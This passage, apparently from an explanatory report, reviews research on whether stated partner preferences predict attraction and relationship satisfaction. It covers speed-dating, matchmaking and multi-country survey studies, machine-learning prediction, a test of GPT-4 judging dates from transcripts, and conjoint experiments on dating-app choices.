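With 12 dates and an unexplained spread of 1.5 points, the standard error of the slope is 0.87 if the trait has a standard deviation of 0.5. That is far too large to tell a slope of 0.5 from one of 0.3. If the trait's standard deviation is 1.5, the standard error falls to 0.29. Tripling the spread of the trait improves precision as much as having nine times as many dates.

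Range also matters if people care about a trait mainly when it is missing. Maya might rule out men who can't hold down a job, yet not care whether a man is a junior lawyer or a partner in the firm. Her preference would be real, but she would have no occasion to act on it in a room full of students at a selective university.

The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that stated preferences can guide attraction when partners differ enough. The researchers deliberately widened the range of partners, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly preferences guide attraction in ordinary dating. There, people have often filtered each other by age, education, photographs and mutual friends before they meet. Stated preferences may therefore affect whom people agree to meet but have little effect on whom they like in person.

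### Small effects in large samples

Later studies found effects of stated preferences even when researchers did not choose the partners. Valentine and colleagues (2020) studied 216 speed daters and found that people who said they valued warmth and trustworthiness responded more strongly to those qualities. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this study found an effect because it had more participants and more dates per event than most earlier studies.

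Their own study, of 1,145 Australian students, was much larger still. The students rated each partner's traits and overall attractiveness after each date, and after all the dates they rated how important nine traits were in an ideal partner. On the level metric, stated importance made a significant difference for four traits: kindness and understanding, intelligence, confidence and creativity. It made no significant difference for the other five: facial attractiveness, bodily attractiveness, ambition, being funny and finding the participant funny.

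If ideals had no effect and the nine tests were independent, the chance of four or more significant results would be less than one in a thousand. The tests aren't independent, since people who seem confident may also seem intelligent, but a single analysis of all nine traits also showed an effect (p = 0.001). These results make it hard to argue that stated preferences have no connection with attraction.

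But the connection is very weak. The average effect was 0.011 and the largest was 0.05, though the researchers' simulation suggests that no single trait out of nine could contribute much more than that.

A subset of 561 students had also said how much of each trait they wanted. The researchers tested whether these students found partners less attractive the further the partners were from the desired amount, in either direction. The link was statistically significant for facial attractiveness, intelligence and being funny. Only intelligence was significant in both tests, so the evidence for a small overall effect is better than the evidence about which traits produce it.

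Earlier analyses of the same project suggest that the ratings contained some information, even after only three minutes. Ratings of intelligence correlated with measured intelligence, and ratings of funniness correlated with how much people laughed. Students' impressions of kindness are harder to check and might well change with longer acquaintance.

### Age limits on 4,500 blind dates

Most of these daters were students of about 20, who had little reason to think about a partner's age. Age mattered more for the people in *No gender differences in attraction to young partners* (Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 4,500 blind dates arranged by Tawkify, an American matchmaking company. The roughly 6,000 daters were aged 22 to 85 and were looking for a long-term partner.

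Age is a useful trait to test because a happy dater can't easily exaggerate a partner's age. Most of the daters had also stated a precise preference by telling the company the oldest partner they would accept. Dolan (2025) reports in *Women also prefer younger romantic partners* that the matchmakers sometimes chose partners older than these limits, which made it possible to test whether the limits mattered.

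According to Nation's *Both men and women prefer younger mates, new study finds*, the daters rated three statements from 1 to 5 after each date: that they had enjoyed the time together, that they were attracted to their date, and that the date seemed like a great romantic partner for them. UC Davis, Eastwick's university, reports that the daters' stated age limits had no bearing on how they responded to their dates. Women generally say they prefer older men, but both sexes were slightly more attracted to younger partners, and to the same extent. There was very little sign that this depended on a woman's income or her date's.

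These results extend the findings from students to older people seriously looking for a partner. But the matchmakers presumably didn't ignore their clients' age limits altogether, so the study suggests only that people are no less attracted to someone slightly over their stated limit. It can't show how a woman of 30 would respond to a man of 70.

People may also set an age limit with later life in mind. A 50-year-old who doesn't want to become a carer at 65 has a good reason to prefer a younger partner, even if they find an older one charming on a date. The study can't show whether such limits predict satisfaction, because it didn't follow the daters into relationships.

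### What questionnaires predict before people meet

Even if single preferences predict little, a computer might find useful patterns in a long questionnaire. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tested this in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017) with the 163 Northwestern students from the 2008 study, whose dates took place in 2005, and another 187 who came to events in 2007. One to two weeks before their dates, the students had answered questions about their personality, values, well-being, dating goals, own traits and ideal partner. Leaving out some unusual questions left 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second.

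They began by splitting each rating of romantic desire into parts:

Maya's desire for Tom = average desire at the event + Maya's actor effect + Tom's partner effect + relationship effect

An actor effect is how much a person desires others in general, and a partner effect is how much others in general desire that person. The relationship effect is how much one person desires another beyond what her actor effect and his partner effect would predict.

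Suppose the average rating at an event is 5 out of 9. Maya is choosy and gives her dates 4 on average, so her actor effect is −1. Tom is popular and receives 6.5 on average, so his partner effect is +1.5. From these figures alone, Maya should rate him 5.5. If she gives him 8, the relationship effect is +2.5. A dating service that promises to find someone especially for Maya is claiming it can predict the relationship effect.

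Researchers can estimate how much of the variation in desire each of these differences accounts for. These shares are called actor variance, partner variance and relationship variance. The students answered three questions about their desire for each partner, so the researchers could also estimate how much of the variation was measurement error.

Joel and colleagues used random forests to predict each part. This machine learning method averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 5,000. Each tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a man describes himself as outgoing and whether a woman wants an outgoing partner. Each tree learns from a random selection of the data, and the researchers measured accuracy on the cases it did not use. The method can find combinations of answers that matter even if no psychologist has thought of them.

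| Part of romantic desire | Share of all variation | How much of this part questionnaires predicted | How much they predicted when trained on 2005 and tested on 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor: how much a person desires others | 12–14% | 5–18% | About 4% |
| Partner: how much others desire a person | 23–26% | 18–27% | About 7% |
| Relationship: desire for one person in particular | 31–36% | None | Less than 0.1% |
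| Measurement error | 27–32% | – | – |

The questionnaires partly predicted who would be popular, mainly because people who called themselves attractive and desirable tended to be right. They also partly predicted who would be keen on others. Students who expected to be choosy generally were, and those who said they wanted a warm, responsive partner tended to like their dates more. That stated preference predicted how much students liked their dates in general, but not which dates they liked.

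Relationship variance was the largest part, and the models could not predict any of it. Most of their scores were below zero, which means they were less accurate than guessing the same average for every couple. Joel had expected more than a hundred measures to predict at least some of it. "I didn't expect we would find zero," she said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Romantic Matches Are Hard to Predict Before People Meet*.

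The questionnaires are therefore of limited use even for the parts they do predict. At best, they predict less than 10% of all the variation in desire (27% of 26% plus 18% of 14%, using the highest figures in the table). A matchmaker could use such a forecast to avoid introducing Maya to men whom few women like, but not to find a man who suited her better than he suited anyone else.

Joel and colleagues checked that their method could find relationship effects by generating artificial data in which desire depended on combinations of preferences and traits. The forests detected those combinations, but the effects of real combinations may be much weaker. The largest effect that Zhao and colleagues found, 0.05, corresponds to about a quarter of 1% of the variation in attraction. Joel and colleagues accept that desire might depend on many tiny effects of this kind, and that finding them might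 take many thousands of participants. Their result is therefore compatible with the small effects in the Australian study.

Their test was also harder than the level metric in one respect. In speed-dating studies, researchers usually compare Maya's ideals with her own impression of Tom. The forests used only Tom's description of himself, and he may think he is funny when Maya does not. This is the right test for a dating service, which has no other information before two people meet, but the predictions can fail even if people like partners they see as fitting their ideals. The students were also similar in age and background. In a more varied group, matching people by age or religion might predict some of the relationship variance.

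### What the meeting reveals

The same method did much better when Joel and colleagues used what the students had written just after each date. The models then predicted between 16% and 29% of relationship variance. The best predictor was how much chemistry a person had felt. This is hardly a forecast, since people rated chemistry and desire within the same two minutes and may not have distinguished between them. But the result does show that the students' liking for particular people was consistent enough to predict from the right information.

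Observers can also detect some of this attraction. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of 964 of the 2007 dates to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They asked it to rate, from 1 to 9, how likely each couple was to exchange contact details, and 23% of the couples did. They also asked people to make similar ratings from 500 of the transcripts or from video recordings.

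| Who judged the date | Correlation with whether the couple matched | Correlation with the daters' own ratings of the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from transcripts | 0.12 | 0.13–0.23 |
| People, from transcripts | 0.13 | 0.33 on average |
| People, from video | 0.31 | 0.46 on average |

A correlation of 0.12 is small. When GPT-4's rating was one standard deviation above average, the couple's chance of matching rose from 23% to about 28%. When the rating from people who watched the videos was that far above average, the chance rose to about 36%. Much of the evidence of attraction therefore seems to lie in faces, voices and gestures, which a transcript leaves out. A newer model might do better, particularly if it could use the video.

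GPT-4 and the human readers also made some of the same mistakes. Both treated a positive tone as a good sign, although its correlation with matching was only 0.05. Couples who talked about money were less likely to match, but neither GPT-4 nor the readers gave this much weight. Adding GPT-4's judgments to the daters' own ratings slightly improved the prediction of matching (p = 0.03), but adding the human readers' judgments did not.

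Two people may match because both are popular, so a model could predict matches by noticing who is charming. Comparing these correlations with the zero that Joel and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 can recognise a special connection. To show that, researchers would have to remove the actor and partner effects and then test whether the transcripts still predicted who liked whom.

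Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues (2022), in *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating*, did separate these effects and used them to predict what happened after the event. They combined the 2005 and 2007 Northwestern events with speed dates at a Toronto comic convention, totaling 559 people and more than 6,600 dates. One event was for men who date men. Couples who matched then answered repeated questionnaires for one to four months.

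A partner's popularity at the event correlated with later interest and contact at 0.22 on average. The relationship effect, which is how much a person liked that partner beyond the partner's popularity and the person's own general keenness, correlated at 0.15. No questionnaire had been able to predict this effect, but once two people had met, it helped to predict what they would do over the following weeks.

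A partner's popularity predicted whether someone remained romantically interested better than particular liking did, with odds ratios of 2.45 and 1.75 (1 means no association). But particular liking better predicted whether the couple met up or wrote to each other, with an odds ratio of 1.43 compared with 1.15 for popularity. Couples were also more likely to stay in touch if the partner had particularly liked the person in return.

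These figures may understate how informative first impressions are, because the questionnaires covered only couples who had matched and so left out most of the people who had made a poor impression. But first impressions also change. Baxter and colleagues cite evidence that general popularity matters less, and particular liking more, as people get to know each other.

Interest and messages over four months don't measure satisfaction with a relationship. To find out whether anything recorded before a first meeting predicts a happy relationship, researchers would have to question people while they were single and follow them until they were in established couples. In 2017, Joel and colleagues knew of no study that had done this.

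## Whether people are happier with partners who match their ideals

After a year with Tom, Maya knows how ambitious he is and what living with his ambition is like. Psychologists expected ideals to matter more at this stage than on a first date, and the first studies of couples seemed to confirm this.

### The ideal standards model

Many of those studies are based on the ideal standards model, which Fletcher, Simpson, Thomas and Giles proposed in 1999. It holds that people compare their partner with three groups of standards: warmth and trustworthiness, vitality and attractiveness, and status and resources. Gerlach, Arslan and colleagues (2017) give the evolutionary reasoning in *Predictive Validity and Adjustment of Ideal Partner Preferences*. A warm partner is likely to be a good parent, a healthy one may pass on good genes, and one with status can help support children.

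If Tom is less ambitious than Maya wanted, the model predicts that she will be less satisfied. She may then press him to change, lower her standard, or come to see him as more ambitious than he is. If she lowers her standard or overestimates his ambition, he will match her standard more closely on a questionnaire as a result of the relationship.

Fletcher and his co-authors found in 1999 that people whose partners matched their ideals more closely reported better relationships, and later studies typically found correlations of 0.20 to 0.40. But those correlations came from the raw pattern metric, which also rises when people simply think well of their partners.

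Other researchers asked people directly how well their partner matched their ideals, but the answers mostly repeated people's ratings of the partner. In a 2015 study that Eastwick and Finkel cite, people's ratings of how attractive their partner was correlated at about 0.90 with their ratings of how well the partner matched their ideal for attractiveness.

### The 2014 meta-analysis and its critics

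*The Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preferences* (Eastwick, Luchies and colleagues, 2014) pooled 97 studies to test whether the usual sex differences in stated preferences also appear in how people respond to real partners. If they do, a partner's looks should affect men's feelings more than women's, and a partner's earning prospects should affect women's feelings more.

The studies ranged from first meetings to marriages. For both sexes, the correlation with romantic feelings was about 0.40 for physical attractiveness and about 0.10 for earning prospects. The differences between the sexes were around 0.03 and never statistically significant. Men and women did differ in the expected way when they judged photographs or descriptions of strangers, but the difference disappeared once people had met.

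A person's sex is a crude proxy for their ideals, since many women care more about looks than many men do. The meta-analysis is therefore stronger evidence against a popular claim about men and women than against the idea that individuals know what they want.

The psychologist David Schmitt objected that evolution need not make people happier with an ideal mate, so researchers should look at outcomes closer to reproduction. Eastwick and Finkel replied that people start and end relationships largely because of how they feel about a partner, so a preference that never affected those feelings could hardly affect reproduction. Even if Schmitt is right about evolution, his argument gives no reason to expect Maya's list to predict her happiness.

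Meltzer and colleagues (2014) found in a study of newlyweds that a partner's looks predicted satisfaction slightly better for husbands than for wives (p = 0.046). They argued that only data like theirs could test this fairly, because the couples were young and married, outsiders had rated their looks, and the analysis controlled for factors such as income. Eastwick and Finkel could not reproduce the result in another dataset that met the same conditions, and they suspect it was a false positive.

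Some critics also suspected that the studies included too few poor or unattractive partners. Eastwick and Finkel accept that this may be true of earning prospects at student speed-dating events, but many studies in the meta-analysis used the actual incomes of representative samples. They also question an experiment by Li and colleagues in which stated preferences mattered when the range of partners was wider. The experiment tested attractiveness with only eight potential partners, so the result could reflect the peculiarities of those eight people.

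According to Driebe, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the predictive validity of ideal partner preferences for future partner traits*, Campbell and Stanton (2014) objected that the available studies had not recorded single people's ideals and then followed those people into relationships. Later researchers acted on this objection.

### The survey in 43 countries

The largest test so far is a 43-country survey by Eastwick and colleagues, published online in October 2024. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the design and planned analyses before anyone collected data. This matters because the choice of analysis can change the result in this field. The 10,358 participants answered in 22 languages, had an average age of 28.5, and were two-thirds women. The researchers classed 5,544 as partnered, in relationships that had lasted 6.3 years on average, and 4,152 as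 single.

| What the researchers used to predict romantic feelings | Everyone | Partnered | Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the average person's ideals | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Fit to the participant's own ideals, uncorrected | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Corrected pattern metric | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Corrected pattern metric, allowing for fit to the average person's ideals | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
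| Level metric, average of 35 traits | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For the pattern metrics, each figure shows how many standard deviations romantic feelings rise when the fit improves by one standard deviation. For the level metric, it shows how much a trait's effect grows when a person's ideal for that trait is one standard deviation higher.

The average person's ideals predicted how someone felt about a partner just as well as that person's own ideals did. When the analysis included both fit to the average person's ideals and fit to the person's distinctive tastes, the effects were 0.34 and 0.11, respectively. People feel more warmly about partners who suit their particular tastes, but the qualities people generally want matter about three times as much.

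Results were similar for partnered and single people, which surprised several of the researchers, who had once believed that ideals matter mainly in established relationships. They suggest that ideals seemed to matter more there because earlier studies of couples tended to use the raw pattern metric, which produces large effects, while studies of first meetings tended to use the level metric, which produces tiny ones.

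Some traits had much larger effects than the average of 0.04. The effect was 0.13 for being religious, 0.09 for being reserved and quiet, and 0.07 for being extraverted. For being considerate, understanding, supportive or a good listener, it was between 0.00 and 0.02. Almost everyone wants a considerate partner, so saying so reveals little about a person, whereas people disagree about whether it is good for a partner to be religious. Across the whole sample, a partner's religiousness had almost no association with romantic feelings (0.04). Combining this with the 0.13 effect gives an association of roughly +0.17 for people whose desire for a religious partner is one standard deviation above average, and −0.09 for those one standard deviation below.

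Culture made little difference in the 43-country survey. An earlier study of 472 people, from 2016, found a corrected effect of 0.22 in Taiwan but 0.05 in the United States, possibly because Americans can more easily try out an unsuitable partner and leave. In the survey, 21 of the significant differences linked to such cultural attitudes went in the predicted direction and 23 went in the opposite direction. The samples probably included few people whose families choose their partners, so the results may not apply to them.

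### Ideals recorded before the relationship

To address Campbell and Stanton's objection, Eastwick and colleagues also surveyed 1,585 Americans twice, about three and a half months apart. Participants gave their ideals in the first survey, then rated a partner in the second.

| Relationship status | Participants | Corrected pattern metric |
|---|---|---|
| With the same partner both times | 709 | 0.24 |
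| Single at first, with a new partner later | 189 | 0.24 |
| Single both times | 687 | 0.01 |

The newly partnered participants could not have adjusted their first answers to suit someone they weren't yet dating, and their ideals still predicted how they felt. This is the best evidence that ideals predict relationship outcomes to some extent. But these relationships were at most a few months old, and with only 189 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.38. The analysis also didn't control for how well partners matched the average person's ideals, an adjustment that nearly halved the effect in the main survey.

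The result for single people is harder to explain. In the main survey, where single people gave their ideals and rated the person they most desired in one sitting, the effect was 0.19. When the two steps were three and a half months apart, the effect disappeared. The researchers suggest that people who stayed single may have changed their ideals after being turned down. It may instead be that single people who have just described their ideals see those qualities in whoever they are keen on. If so, some of the 0.19 came from asking both sets of questions together. This would also fit the weak results from speed-dating, where people usually give their ideals days before they meet anyone.

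People are less able to flatter their partners when reporting their level of education than when rating their other traits. Even so, the level metric for education was about as large as for the average trait, at 0.06 in the main survey and 0.03 among partnered people. Flattery therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, although education is only one trait.

### Which traits people misjudge

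Eastwick and colleagues also ranked the 35 traits by how desirable people said each trait was and by how strongly it predicted romantic feelings. The two rankings broadly agreed. Loyalty ranked first for stated desirability and second for predicting feelings, and being supportive ranked third on both. But some traits ranked very differently on the two lists.

| Trait | Rank by what people said | Rank by what predicted feelings |
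|---|---|---|
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
| Sexy | 19 | 6 |
| Attractive | 16 | 8 |
| A good listener | 5 | 14 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
| Calm, emotionally stable | 12 | 20 |
| Confident | 17 | 26 |

Both sexes understated how much looks mattered to them. On average, men ranked "attractive", "nice body" and "sexy" about 6 places too low, and women ranked them about 13 places too low. Men also ranked ambition, financial security and a good job about 4 places too low, while women ranked them about 4 places too high. Although men and women ranked these traits differently, they responded to them in almost the same way. Looks had an effect of 0.46 for heterosexual men and 0.45 for heterosexual women, and earning potential had effects of 0.27 and 0.28.

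Even with 8,300 people, this survey can't rule out that women give earning potential more weight than men do. Women's stated ideals for it were 0.71 standard deviations higher than men's, and the level metric for the three traits averaged about 0.05. If women followed their ideals to that extent, they would give earning potential only about 0.04 more weight than men do (0.71 × 0.05), which is about the size of the margin of error for comparing the sexes in this sample.

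The rankings may also exaggerate how poorly people know themselves. Someone in love is likely to find their partner sexy and to like how they smell, so these ratings may partly reflect romantic feelings instead of causing them. Ratings of patience are probably less affected. The rating for "a good lover" is especially doubtful, since many single participants had presumably never slept with the person they were rating.

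### How ideals change to fit the partner

Gerlach and colleagues studied 763 single people in Germany to measure how far people adjust their ideals to a new partner. Five months later, 258 of them were in some kind of relationship. Their original ideals predicted how they rated their new partners on attractiveness, on status, and on confidence and humour. The link for warmth was not significant, probably because nearly everyone wanted a great deal of it.

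The researchers then calculated how far each person's ideals had moved towards the new partner:

adjustment = (first ideal − later ideal) / (first ideal − partner's rating)

If Maya first wanted 7 out of 7 for ambition, rates her partner Tom at 5 and now wants 6, she has closed half the gap, so her adjustment is (7 − 6)/(7 − 5) = 0.5. Leaving out extreme values, people closed 39% of the gap on average when their partners fell short of their ideals, but only 1% when their partners exceeded them. People seem to lower their standards for a disappointing partner but not to raise them for an impressive one.

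Some of the 39% may be a statistical artefact. A person who happens to give an unusually high answer the first time is more likely to end up with a partner who "falls short", and also more likely to give a lower answer the second time, whatever the partner is like. Single people's ideals also fell somewhat on three of the four groups of traits. First and later answers correlated at 0.57 among people who had found a partner and 0.69 among those who hadn't, which is stronger evidence that new relationships make ideals less stable.

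Break-ups can mislead researchers too. Suppose people chose partners at random but left those who fell too far short of their ideals. The remaining couples would be well matched, even though nobody had used ideals to choose a partner. A survey of these couples might also underestimate how much mismatches reduce happiness, because the people made unhappiest by a mismatch would already have left.

To reduce these problems, Driebe and colleagues followed up in 2019 with people who had described their ideals at a Berlin speed-dating event in 2006. The final sample of 178 people rated 322 relationships from the intervening years, including 196 that had ended. Partners' traits correlated at 0.15 with the ideals people had described in 2006 and at 0.23 with their ideals at the follow-up. People adjusting their ideals to fit their partners would produce this difference, though ideals may also have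 changed for other reasons.

The 2006 ideals predicted relationship quality in some analyses but not others. People reported better relationships with partners who were closer to their ideals by Euclidean distance (0.42), but this link fell to 0.13 after allowing for how positively they rated the partner overall. The corrected pattern metric had no statistically significant link with relationship quality (0.07). It predicted commitment to a current partner (0.18), but not how long relationships lasted or who ended them. The level metric was significant in only 2 of 32 tests, about what chance would produce, although both of those tests involved how family-oriented the partner was.

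The estimate of 0.07 has a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.18, so it is consistent with both no effect and the 0.11 found in the 43-country survey. People also had to rate former partners from memory, sometimes more than ten years after the relationship ended, and a bitter break-up could easily bias those ratings.

People's ideals don't simply describe their current partner. A companion paper by Driebe, Stern and colleagues, *Stability and change of individual differences in ideal partner preferences*, found that people's ideals for a trait correlated at 0.42 across the 13 years. But the changes people perceived in their ideals correlated only weakly with the real changes, at 0.20, so researchers can't recover someone's earlier ideals by asking what they used to want.

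### Judgements of the relationship

Other information might predict satisfaction better than ideals do. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick, Allison and many collaborators, 2020) combined 43 studies that had followed more than 11,000 couples over time. It used random forests, the method that had failed to predict special attraction between speed daters, to compare how well two kinds of information predicted relationship quality. One was people's judgements of the relationship, such as how committed their partner seemed, how appreciated they felt and how often they argued. The other was characteristics of the individuals, including personality, anxiety, alcohol use, family history and demographic details, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *What a groundbreaking study on 43 data sets reveals about relationship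 satisfaction*.

| Information from the start of the study | Variation in relationship quality it predicted at the start | Variation it predicted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of the relationship | Up to 45% | Up to 18% |
| Characteristics of the individuals | Up to 21% | Up to 12% |

Once the model included a person's judgements of the relationship, adding individual characteristics did not improve its predictions. A person's own answers predicted two to four times as much of the variation as their partner's answers. Knowing whether Maya is prone to depression would help more in forecasting her satisfaction than having Tom's description of himself. None of the information was much use for predicting whether a relationship would get better or worse.

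The 45% probably overstates how much these judgements explain. Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, gave 3,439 Americans questions from 34 common relationship measures. A single factor, how good people felt about the relationship overall, accounted for most of what the answers had in common. Someone who is happy but can't remember how often their partner hugged them last week may assume it was often. Judgements of trust or appreciation may therefore predict satisfaction largely because they are themselves measures of satisfaction.

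This makes the comparison with individual characteristics less fair than it looks. The judgements still have some use as forecasts, since they predicted up to 18% of the variation at the end of the studies. But people can make them only once they are in the relationship, so they can help in counselling couples but not in matching people.

### What a matchmaker could gain

Suppose a matchmaker can choose between two men for Maya, and has one score for how well each would suit her. If the score were useless, she would be happier with the higher-scoring man 50% of the time. For a score that correlates with satisfaction at r, and bell-shaped distributions, the probability is

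50% + arcsin(r)/π

The effects from the 43-country survey then give these probabilities, if they apply to men Maya hasn't met:

| What the score measures | Effect | Chance that Maya prefers the higher-scoring man |
|---|---|---|
| Match on one typical trait | 0.04 | 51% |
| Her distinctive tastes, allowing for fit to the average person's ideals | 0.11 | 54% |
| Her distinctive tastes alone | 0.19 | 56% |
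| Fit to the average person's ideals | 0.37 | 62% |

A matchmaker with many candidates could do better by picking the man who best matches Maya's ideals. The best match among 100 men would score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With an effect of 0.11, Maya's expected satisfaction would be 0.28 standard deviations higher than with a man picked at random. If satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points on her seven-point scale, she would gain a third of a point.

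Even this is optimistic, because participants in the survey rated people they already knew, while a matchmaker has only the men's descriptions of themselves. Gerlach and colleagues found that such descriptions correlated with partners' ratings at only about 0.4 in 160 couples. Eastwick and colleagues guess that using self-descriptions would cut the corrected effect from 0.19 to about 0.10. If the 0.11 shrank in proportion, choosing the best of 100 men would raise Maya's satisfaction by less than a fifth of a point.

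A dating company with a million clients might find that worthwhile, but Maya would never notice it. The matchmaker would probably learn more by asking whether she wants someone religious or quiet than whether she wants someone kind.

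## What conjoint experiments and dating-app choices reveal

Maya's swipes might help a matchmaker more than her list does. She makes dozens of them in an evening, and each one is a revealed preference. But if Tom's profile has a good photograph, a friendly first line and a height of six feet, a researcher who knows only that Maya swiped right on it can't tell which of these led her to do so.

Collecting thousands of swipes doesn't entirely solve the problem, because advantages tend to go together. Men with good photographs may also write better bios or have better jobs. In a conjoint experiment, researchers avoid this by inventing the profiles.

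### How a conjoint experiment works

Researchers first choose which attributes to study and what levels each can take. For example, a photograph might be good or plain, and a bio funny or dull. A computer then builds each profile by picking a random level for every attribute. In the usual task, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes, participants repeatedly choose between two such profiles.

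Suppose 40 people each make ten choices. They see 800 profiles and choose 400 of them, with these invented results:

| Photograph | Bio | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Funny | 200 | 144 | 72% |
| Good | Dull | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| Plain | Funny | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Plain | Dull | 200 | 52 | 26% |

The average effect of an attribute is a subtraction:

average effect = share chosen with the attribute − share chosen without it

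People chose 268 of the 400 profiles with a good photograph (67%) and 132 of the 400 with a plain one (33%), so a good photograph raised the chance of selection by 34 percentage points. A funny bio raised it by 12 points, from 44% to 56%. Funny bios were equally common with good and plain photographs, so they can't account for any of the 34 points.

A funny bio adds 14 points to a profile with a plain photograph but only 10 to one with a good photograph, which average to 12. If most profiles on a real app had good photographs, the average would be closer to 10. *Introducing the visual conjoint with an application to candidate evaluation* cites an argument by De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) that we learn less about the real world from experiments that make every level of an attribute equally common than from ones that copy the actual mix.

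The result is also an average over people. If half the participants were 30 points more likely to choose a religious man and the other half 30 points less likely, the average effect of religion would be zero, even though everyone cared about it. EGAP notes that researchers generally use these experiments to learn about a group, not individuals.

Participants in conjoint experiments choose among hypothetical people, so their answers fall between stated and revealed preferences. Many social scientists class them as stated preferences because the choices have no consequences.

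### Choices on a simulated dating app

In *The relative importance of looks, height, job, bio, intelligence, and homophily*, Witmer, Rosenbusch and Meral (2025) ran a conjoint experiment with 445 single dating-app users in Germany, 224 women and 221 men aged 18 to 35. The participants belonged to a survey panel and were told they were trying out a new dating app. Each made 12 decisions, 5,340 in total. For each decision, they saw three profiles side by side and could match with one or none.

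Each profile had an AI-generated picture, a short bio taken from the dating app Tinder, a height, an occupation and an IQ score between 80 and 120. Other Germans had rated how attractive the pictures, bios and occupations were. Participants rated their own looks and gave their height and estimated IQ, so the researchers could test whether people chose others like themselves.

The researchers estimated the effects with a formula of the same shape as the one that connects rewards to choices in a reward model:

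P(chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + 0.80 × looks + 0.12 × IQ + …)))

Each attribute is measured in standard deviations. An average profile had about a 25% chance of selection, so *a* is about −1.10. Improving the picture by one standard deviation raises the sum to −0.30 and the chance to 43%, an 18-point increase that the researchers round to 20. Raising IQ by one standard deviation increases the chance by only 2 points.

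| Attribute | What the researchers predicted | Estimated effect | Chance of selection after a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of picture | Most important for everyone, especially men | 0.80 | 43% |
| IQ score | Helps, especially when women choose | 0.12 | 27% |
| Attractiveness of bio | Helps | 0.11 | 27% |
| Height | Helps men, harms women | 0.05 | 26% |
| Attractiveness of occupation | Second most important to women, least important to men | About 0.03, possibly zero | 26% |
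| Similarity in looks, IQ or height | Helps | 0.06–0.08 | 26–27% |

Witmer and colleagues had preregistered these predictions, based on surveys of what people say they want and on earlier studies of dating. Looks had the largest effect, as they predicted, but the effects of the other attributes were 7 to 20 times smaller. They found none of the predicted differences between men and women. Men matched with more people than women did, but both sexes gave the attributes about the same weight.

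This evidence is stronger for looks than for intelligence. For looks, the plausible difference between the sexes was at most 0.13, small compared with an effect of 0.80. The range of plausible differences was about as wide for intelligence, but the effect was only 0.12, so one sex could care a good deal more about IQ than the other without the study detecting it.

An IQ score is also an odd way to show intelligence. Dating apps don't normally display one, and Witmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a clever partner may really want good conversation or a shared sense of humour, which IQ tests may capture poorly. Maya might ignore a score of 118 and still be charmed by a man who talks well about books.

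The bios pose a different problem because people disagreed about which were good. Differences in how well liked the bios were overall explained only 2% of the variation in ratings of women's bios and 8% for men's, compared with about a quarter for pictures. The experiment tested whether bios that people on average found attractive won more matches, so it would miss the effect of a bio that appealed strongly to one person but not to others. The small effect shows that a generally appealing bio helps little, but it doesn't show that daters ignore what they read.

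The size of a standard deviation also matters. It was larger for pictures than for bios, because the average ratings of women's pictures spanned nearly three points on a seven-point scale and those of their bios only about one. Witmer and colleagues had trouble getting image generators to produce unattractive people, and they suspect that a wider range of faces would have made looks matter even more.

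They compared what people in general choose with what people in general say, but didn't ask their own participants what they wanted in a partner. So they can't show whether the participants who would have said they didn't care about looks really cared less.

### Politics on British profiles

Sleiman, Melios and Dolan (2025), in *Sleeping with the enemy*, came to a different conclusion about the sexes. They recruited 3,000 unmarried people aged 18 to 40 in the United Kingdom and had each person make 16 choices. The profiles varied by party, tolerance of the other party's supporters, traditional or progressive views, race, education, diet, looks and height. A Conservative's profile might say "No Lefties" or "open to match with anyone".

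| Attribute | Rise in chance of selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Open to dating the other party's supporters | 19.9 |
| Supports the participant's own party | 18.2 |
| Attractive picture | 18.2 |
| Has a degree | 6.8 |

An attractive picture added 25.7 points when men chose and 14.9 when women did. Women favoured tall men by 6.2 points, while men hardly responded to a woman's height. People report these kinds of differences in surveys, but Witmer and colleagues did not find them.

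One possible reason is that Sleiman and colleagues used only two levels of attractiveness. If their attractive and unattractive women differed more in looks than their attractive and unattractive men did, men would seem to care more about looks than women even if both sexes had the same tastes. The difference could also be real, and the two studies were done in different countries, so together they don't settle the question.

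Politics mattered as much as looks in this experiment, but that depended partly on the mix of profiles. Openness to the other side added about 28 points for profiles of opposing-party supporters, but only about 12 for supporters of the participant's own party. With equal numbers of each, the average is 20. In a town where 80% of daters share the participant's politics, the average would be about 15 (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 28).

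A short profile that states a party also makes people think about politics. In *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, Fu and Li (2024) argue that drawing attention to an attribute in this way can exaggerate its effect, reverse its direction or change which attribute seems most important. Other research on politics and dating suggests that exaggeration is a real possibility. Sleiman and colleagues describe the effects of politics as subtle in Huber and Malhotra's *Political Homophily in Social Relationships* (2017), which used behaviour on a real dating site, but pronounced in a 2016 experiment. *The Democracy of Dating* (2020) tried to resolve this disagreement with five more survey experiments. Participants rated supporters of the other party as less attractive and less dateable, but survey experiments can't show how much politics matters on a real app.

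### Why a dislike can say more than a wish

Dolan (2026), in *New study reveals why young Americans penalize opposing political views when dating*, reports that young Americans on dating apps reject supporters of the other party much more strongly than they favour supporters of their own. Politics may therefore affect their choices mainly by putting them off people they disagree with.

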